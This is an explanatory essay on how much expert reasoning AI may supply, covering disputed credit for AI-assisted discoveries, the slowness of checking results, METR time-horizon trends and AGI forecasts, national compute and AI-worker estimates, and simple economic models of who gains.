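On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and new ones can become tools for medicine or industry. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

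Both statements can be true. "Helped to discover" could equally describe a model that worked out what the enzymes do from a few hints or one that tidied up an explanation the group had nearly reached. To find out which happened, somebody would have to read what the scientists told Claude, and in what order, along with its replies. A better test would be to give the same model only what was public before the group began using it and see whether it reached the same conclusion. Finding out how long the group would have needed without Claude would be much harder, since nobody can rerun those four years.

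Credit might be hard to divide even with a complete record. If Claude could not have found the system without the group's data, and the group would not have understood its data without Claude, no percentage describes their shares of the credit. Anyone counting discoveries by country could list this one under Denmark or the United States, depending on which contribution they counted.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes is better documented but still unresolved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent most of a year on related problems with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for frictionless fluids under an outside force. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it launched its own effort. Buckmaster suggested in a statement that OpenAI's researchers or agents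 may have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denies this and says that nobody there saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Even if OpenAI is right about the data, the rumour was useful. A mathematician who hears that a problem has been solved knows that a solution is within reach, and doubt about that often stops people from spending years on a problem. The rumour prompted OpenAI to start, but it didn't tell the company exactly where to look, since OpenAI tried its agents on all the open Millennium problems.

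Both teams also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had built singularities by stacking an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the outside force in their construction was not smooth. The AI-assisted teams appear to have supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. AI did the best reasoning on Navier–Stokes if the measure is the final proof, but the idea that made the proof possible came from these two mathematicians.

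Credit affects what researchers will share. Terence Tao warned that even a rumour of someone's progress can now set off a huge AI effort to finish the problem first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). This would hurt AI companies too, since their models depend on published work such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

### When results arrive faster than experts can check them

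If an expert needs two weeks to check one of OpenAI's manuscripts properly, checking the whole release would take one person nearly 30 years. Several hundred mathematicians could in principle finish within weeks, but each can judge only a small part of it, and they have their own research to do. Hindustan Times expects it will probably take years to work out what the model has achieved. The advisory group of nine mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the results. It called their publication the beginning of a process of human understanding, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

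Lean removes much of this work, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant. This was quick for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short to state and familiar to thousands of people. It will take longer for an obscure conjecture that depends on pages of specialised definitions.

Mathematicians can use some results without understanding the proof. Many theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and anyone who trusts the Lean check can now drop that assumption, although Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of his own proof. Not understanding a proof is a much bigger problem when mathematicians hope to learn a method from it and apply it elsewhere. This is often why they wanted the proof, and it is hard to learn a method from 17 million lines of code. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in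 an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it.

AI could do more of the checking itself. thezvi says the published summaries of the model's reasoning show a large share of its effort going into verification. But checking by a different model can also go wrong. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, the answer was that the result was a serious hallucination. That answer may have been right, or the model may have been unable to follow the proof, and only an expert or a Lean proof could settle which.

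Outside mathematics there is usually no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs automatically. To check a claim about an enzyme, scientists have to make the protein and test it. A model can suggest a thousand promising enzymes in an afternoon, which is much faster than a laboratory can test them. In these fields, human checking and slow experiments limit how quickly AI's results become usable knowledge, and a country that doubled its AI output without adding laboratories or specialists might see little difference at first.

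The specialists who can do this checking are largely the highly able people whose reasoning AI is supposed to replace. AI may also discourage people from joining them. Roberts reports that mathematicians worry about the value of graduate study. A student who sees a model solve her thesis problem in three hours may choose another career, which would leave one fewer person able to check the model's work in ten years.

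## Forecasts and expert surveys

To estimate when AI could do most top-level reasoning, forecasters either extend a trend or ask people. Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue at a similar rate and that the quantity on the chart is a good stand-in for reasoning ability. People can account for things the chart leaves out, such as a coming chip shortage, but asking them assumes that they know something useful about the future and that they all understand the question in the same way.

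### METR's time horizon

The trend forecasters most often extend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

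METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization measures a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks. It pays specialists in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

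*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has doubled about every four months since 2024.

The method works only if the model fails a reasonable number of tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing few of them. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview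 in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

Sixteen hours is two working days. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.3 times to reach it. That would take about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 23 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in June 2027 or April 2028.

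METR has since added much longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is two doublings from 40 hours. Counting from Astra's release in September, models would reach month-long tasks in April 2027 at the new rate, or in November 2027 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

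### What a month-long task would mean

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of its failures, and somebody still has to notice which answers are wrong. Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success, a quarter of the 16 hours or more that METR estimated at 50%. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so the dates above would be 8 to 14 months later for work that needs 80% reliability.

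METR's tasks are also much cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained, their goals are clear and a computer can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes further differences that METR itself lists, including that the tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that couldn't finish a clean two-hour task would hardly manage a messy one. But METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks. It also found, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that time horizons on other kinds of task have grown similarly from very different starting points.

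METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest how much the messiness of real work shortens these horizons. A November follow-up from OpenAI, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours for this work, not a week. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes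 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while the companies estimate the time for someone who knows the work. Such a person can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap at OpenAI is about threefold, or less than two doublings. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October, which is more worrying for anyone extending METR's trend. It could have grown partly because staff gave the agents harder work as the models improved.

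Even with a reliable trend, forecasters would still need to know which length of task is long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will replace programmers, but they say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to that point, or whether any finite one would.

### Different questions, different dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028.

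The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates would be later if they took into account the chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

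The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Metaculus lets anyone forecast, and its dates here are from July 2026. OpenAI's date is its own target, which The Indian Express also mentions in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
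| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher can advance deep learning and alignment | Target: March 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a Turing test, a reading test and a school maths test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
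| Metaculus | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

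The wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked about two milestones, one for tasks and one for occupations. They are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but researchers in the same survey put them 69 years apart. Metaculus' two dates differ by four years, and the later one depends on whether a robot can assemble a model car, which has little to do with top-level reasoning.

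Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI Futures Project's standard, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, is if anything harder to meet than the institute's, beating a 90th-percentile professional at desk work. The institute's definition covers "every" occupation, so one occupation where AI lags could delay its date, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 years. The institute's panel also answered before AI's mathematical results of the summer and autumn, so some of the gap may be out of date. The rest looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

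None of these questions is about what share of a society's reasoning AI will do. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is a forecast about peak ability. The institute's AGI would fall short of peak ability, since one professional in ten is better than the 90th percentile, but it could supply a huge volume of competent work. AI Impacts' condition that machines be cheaper also makes a large volume of AI work more likely. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" comes closest to addressing AI's share of reasoning because it depends on what a company would choose to rely on, though it covers only AI research.

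### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 a year. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026).

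In recursive self-improvement, AI would help to build better AI, which would then help even more, so progress could keep accelerating. Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was, and METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the extra speed. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was helping.

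Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is two years of progress in one. The company said in August that its models had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

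There are other possible explanations for the jump. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for much of this period, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the whole industry since late 2024. If AI were nearly doubling the pace of progress wherever researchers used it heavily, OpenAI's index would probably have risen faster.

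Anthropic's staff report being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. Even if AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, that is a much smaller gain. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or something other than their work, such as the chips needed for experiments, limits how fast the models improve. METR says it found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

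### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Some of the recent speed may be a one-off. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. While this was a small part of their computing budgets, they could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Once it makes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow from about tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027. If The Information's figure is right, this slowdown hasn't happened yet, because doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

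AI research is also getting expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that rate would make that nearly $800,000 a day, so the growth has to slow, even though OpenAI pays less than list price. People can still be cheaper than agents on hard problems. METR compared the two on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The best agents were better value than people only up to about $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Astra was not among the six models tested.

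Physical supply could also impose a limit. 一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that in December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that allowed for power shortages, delays in building data centres and a limited supply of chips. The model forecast fully automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* overestimated what AI could do by now. Naam says it forecast that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people several months, on a scale like METR's, while the best models have reached about a week. In February 2026 its authors judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

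Nine months later, they thought they had overcorrected. By their reading of METR's report, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, thezvi reports. If METR is right, the original scenario expected this acceleration too late, though it also expected the length of tasks AI can complete to grow too quickly.

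Simple trend extrapolations have also underestimated progress. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* applied the faster four-month trend, in an exercise it called irresponsible, and predicted that AI would be able to do month-long tasks by the end of 2027. The latest figures suggest spring of that year. Large surveys have also shifted towards faster progress. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected machines to beat people at every task 13 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 had, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

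thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. The AI Futures Project supports its own higher estimate with several extrapolations, most of which point to 2027. But they aren't independent of one another. Several start from METR's estimate of the acceleration, and others use Anthropic's figures on automation or what AI company staff say about their own productivity. If METR has guessed too high about AI's share of the extra speed, several of these dates will move back together.

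## How many AI workers a country's chips could run

Even if AI learns to do expert work by the earliest dates in these forecasts, the amount it does will depend on chips. One line of arithmetic gives a rough estimate:

AI worker-equivalents = chips × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second needed to match one expert

An AI worker-equivalent is the amount of inference that would match one skilled person's work over the same time. Chips differ in power, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing capacity. Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of tokens a country's chips can produce each second, and dividing that by the last term gives the number of AI worker-equivalents they could run.

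### A worked example for the United States

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the United States had about 10.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 3.4 million in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2023. They started from projections of data centres' electricity use, then worked out how much calculation each type of chip does with that electricity. Chip sales provide a check on this estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. If three quarters of those were in the United States, the country had 9 to 12 million running. So 10.7 million is plausible for the end of 2025, but probably too high as an average for the year.

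Korinek and McKelvey had hardly any data on how companies divide their chips between training and inference, so they assumed that half do inference and half do training and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found a roughly even split at OpenAI in 2025, but one company is weak evidence for a whole country. Many chips don't run frontier models but do other work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show people. The worked example therefore shows what half of America's chips could do if all of those chips ran a model like GPT-5, which is very different from what they were actually doing.

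The other two inputs come from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation that Denain, Ho and Sevilla published in October 2025. They estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and could produce 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day, or 240 to 2,400 per second per chip. The range is wide because they had to guess how large GPT-5 is and how much of a chip's capacity does useful work. They also made an estimate from ChatGPT's traffic, about 4 billion messages a day, and got 20 trillion tokens a day. Their final median was 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 per second per chip.

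They estimated the tokens needed to match a person in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. Chips can spread that day's work over 24 hours, so the full range of 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day works out to 2.8 to 93 tokens per second.

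| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States, 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 10.7 million | 10.7 million | 10.7 million |
| Share used for inference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tokens per second per chip | 240 | 460 | 2,400 |
| Tokens per second to match one expert | 93 | 31 | 2.8 |
| AI worker-equivalents | 14 million | 80 million | 4.6 billion |

The middle case uses the number of tokens per worker that Epoch AI's median result implies. The high case is more than 300 times the low one, mostly because nobody knows how many tokens an AI needs to match an expert. The high case is also the least believable, since it treats one GPT-5 token as equal to one token of human thought, although GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many on METR's tasks. Using only the METR figures and the median chip speed narrows the range to between 26 million and 265 million workers.

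Two cruder methods give lower numbers. Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do, which would give the United States about 32 million workers. Other researchers have divided compute by the processing power of a human brain, which would give just over 1 million workers. But estimates of the brain's processing power are very uncertain, and a model need not work the way a brain does to do the same job.

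### Comparing the result with 50 million geniuses

Amodei's 50 million falls between the low and middle cases, but he offered it as an illustration and didn't derive it from a number of chips. The closest his essay comes to a calculation is a remark that the computing clusters projected for about 2027 could run millions of copies of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much work as 50 million people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading AI company will run that many copies at that speed at the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute, but it assumes large gains in efficiency before then.

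Amodei also supposes that his 50 million geniuses can each take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If so, they are equivalent to 500 million workers, about six times as many as in the middle case. Without this speed advantage, 50 million workers would need about 3.3 million chips in the middle case. In the low case they would need 19 million, nearly as many AI chips as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

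Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. If half of US chips did inference, the United States had roughly 11 times OpenAI's inference compute, enough for about 80 million digital workers. Epoch said that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the estimate covers only tasks that AI can do.

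### How fast the number could grow

The 2025 count is already out of date. Epoch expected the world's compute to roughly triple again in 2026. If America's compute also tripled, the middle case would now be about 240 million workers, even if efficiency hasn't improved since GPT-5.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that growth in the number of AI workers matters more than the current number. By their estimate, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Total research effort would barely change at first and then rise very steeply. If AI contributed 1% as much research as people do today, it would contribute 25% as much after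 one year and about six times as much after two.

Later data suggest that the 25-fold figure is not too high. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American inference output, adjusted for quality, grew about 39-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. But both figures measure how quickly a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A country that always uses the newest model gains less, because newer models tend to produce more tokens per answer. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that tokens per answer grow about 2.2-fold a year on benchmark questions.

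MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison also favours AI, because they count its gains from better software and more compute but measure human effort mainly by the number of researchers. Human researchers get better software and more compute too, including AI itself. The comparison therefore overstates the gap, but human productivity would have to rise enormously to approach 25-fold growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they may have underestimated AI, because developers can use efficiency gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies. Even if AI stopped improving once companies could no longer scale up, they would expect the compute and software behind AI research to grow more than tenfold a year over the decade.

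### Each country's share of the chips

Two estimates from 2025 data give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, but China's share is 15% in Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* and about 10% in an Epoch estimate cited in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* uses the 15% figure and gives the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for all other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states.

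RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and could therefore deploy far more AI workers. Avi Parrack puts the ratio at nine in Forethought's *Our research*. Dan Wang puts it at seven in his Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* (12 November 2026) and adds that the gap is still widening. Segal's shares imply a ratio of only five.

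Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Segal's figures are for clusters, large groups of chips that work together. Epoch's dataset of clusters covers only about 10–20% of the world's total cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries. If Chinese companies are more secretive about their clusters than American companies are, the 15% figure would be too low. Sales data cover far more chips, but researchers have to infer who bought them.

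Estimates also differ in whether they count chips by location or by owner. Korinek and McKelvey count chips in the United States, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies. By ownership, the American share must be above 71%, because Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned that much at the end of 2025.

China's total is especially uncertain because of smuggled chips, which Epoch's ownership figures leave out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, or a tenth of the chips sold worldwide. As evidence of smuggling, Epoch cites trade records for 2024–25, in which China reported $3.8 billion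 of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of such exports.

A country's share of compute depends on the unit used to measure it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the chips' power capacity. Its share of calculation would be lower if its chips do less per watt than other countries' chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's compute, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that this ranking uses rated performance, which real performance may not match. Epoch AI also notes that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, because inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory.

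The ratio between two countries' numbers of AI workers is much more reliable than either number. The most uncertain input is the number of tokens needed to match an expert, and if both countries run similar models, it is the same for both and cancels out. If the United States could run 80 million workers, China could run between 8 and 16 million. Each 1% of the world's compute would support about 1 million, so the European Union could run around 5 million. These comparisons are less reliable if the countries' models differ in ability, and Wang thinks China's leading developers are six to nine months behind America's.

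### Chips and electricity as limits

No country can quickly increase its supply of chips on its own. IAPS estimates that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

Money is also becoming a limit. Companies are now investing close to $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. The five developers with the most compute probably still used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If the top two started with 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling their compute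 every year would require the whole industry to more than double its investment each year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI data centres used $12 billion of electricity in 2025 to supply compute worth $219 billion at rental prices. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s, needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. In the middle case, that is about 45 watts per AI worker, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses.

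Building enough power stations is harder than paying for the electricity. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. China therefore has plenty of electricity, but it has too few chips, largely because of American export controls. Wang used to think China's strength in construction would win in the long run, but he has changed his mind, partly because he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also predicts that China won't catch up soon and will stay at about 15% through 2027.

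Europe 2031 lists planned projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than Europe's projected 21 gigawatts in 2031. It expects all countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11% of the world's compute together by the end of the decade. Companies often delay or shrink such projects, and Europe 2031 acknowledges that the largest are riskier in these countries than in the United States or Europe.

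### Why AI workers are not geniuses

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so a country's 80 million AI workers would not be 80 million independent minds. If the model is wrong about the toxicity of a certain kind of compound, every laboratory that uses it may make the same error. Taking a vote among a thousand copies removes only the errors that vary from copy to copy.

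Extra attempts also bring diminishing returns. Suppose a model always solves a third of a country's problems, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did on two-hour software tasks. One attempt per problem would solve 50% of them, two would solve 58%, and ten would solve just under 67%. Ten attempts would therefore use ten times the chips to solve only a third more problems than one attempt. If the model instead had an even chance on every problem, ten attempts would solve 99.9% of them.

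Letting a model think for longer has limits too. James Tillman of Forethought distinguishes between methods that keep improving answers as the model uses more compute and methods that stop helping once it uses more than it ever did on a task in training. More inference can partly make up for less training, but MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment with a simple board game in which a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times as much inference to play equally well. A country that runs a weaker model would need more chips for each AI worker, and on some problems no number of chips would be enough. For example, larger budgets didn't help Astra with most of Epoch's Erdős conjectures.

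MacAskill and Moorhouse use a chess game to illustrate how one very able person can beat many less able people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, won a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world's side, and tens of thousands of people analysed the suggestions and voted.

The hardest problems that AI has solved used far more compute than one worker's share. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, cost several million dollars. All the American compute used for inference in 2025 was worth about $110 billion at rental prices. At an assumed $5 million each, it could have run about 22,000 such efforts, though each would need a problem that the model could solve.

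## What economic models say about who gains

Economists use models to study how much richer a country would become if its chips could run 80 million AI workers, and which of its people would benefit. These models are sets of equations that describe how inputs such as labour and machines combine to produce output. A model shows which assumptions its answer depends on, though it can't prove that those assumptions are true. The first question is how much a country gains from extra reasoning when nothing else changes.

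### Ten times the reasoning, 22% more output

Economists often describe two inputs that need each other with this formula:

Y = [a·R^ρ + (1−a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is reasoning, and X is everything else, such as factories, land, electricity, physical work and courts. When R and X both start at 1, the weight a is reasoning's share of total costs. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, enough extra reasoning could make up for having no factories. When ρ is below zero, a country needs both inputs, and whichever is scarce limits output.

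If a = 0.2 and ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (0.2/R + 0.8/X), so output also starts at 1. Multiplying reasoning by ten shrinks the first term from 0.2 to 0.02 and raises output to 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22, a gain of 22%. Unlimited reasoning removes that term, but output rises only to 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so the most a country can gain from reasoning alone is 25%. Doubling reasoning gives 11%, nearly half of that maximum.

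The formula also gives a first estimate of who gains. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. If the amount of reasoning rises tenfold, the price of a unit of reasoning falls by 98.5%, so total income from reasoning falls by 85%. Income from all other inputs rises by 49%. A consultant who sells the same reasoning as the AI would lose nearly all her income, while electricians and landowners would earn more.

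Something similar has already happened with computers. They improved enormously from 1985 to 2025, but information technology's share of GDP stayed between about 2% and a little over 3%, according to slides by Jones (2025), a growth economist at Stanford University.

Reasoning raises output much more if it can also improve X. If better research doubles the productivity of X, ten times the reasoning raises output to 2.4 times its starting level instead of 1.22. Faster growth in X also raises output. With unlimited reasoning, output after 20 years would be 1.9 times its starting level if X grew 2% a year, and 3.3 times if X grew 5% a year. Robots help by moving work out of X and into the part of the economy that AI can do. If AI and robots could do half of X without limit, the ceiling on output would rise from 1.25 to 2.5 times its starting level.

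### Jones on weak links

Jones calls tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The example above has an elasticity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 25%. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which would lower the ceiling to 10%. An elasticity of 0.75 would raise it to 95%, and at 1 or more there would be no ceiling. They cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for labour and capital, but it comes from an economy in which machines couldn't do most expert work.

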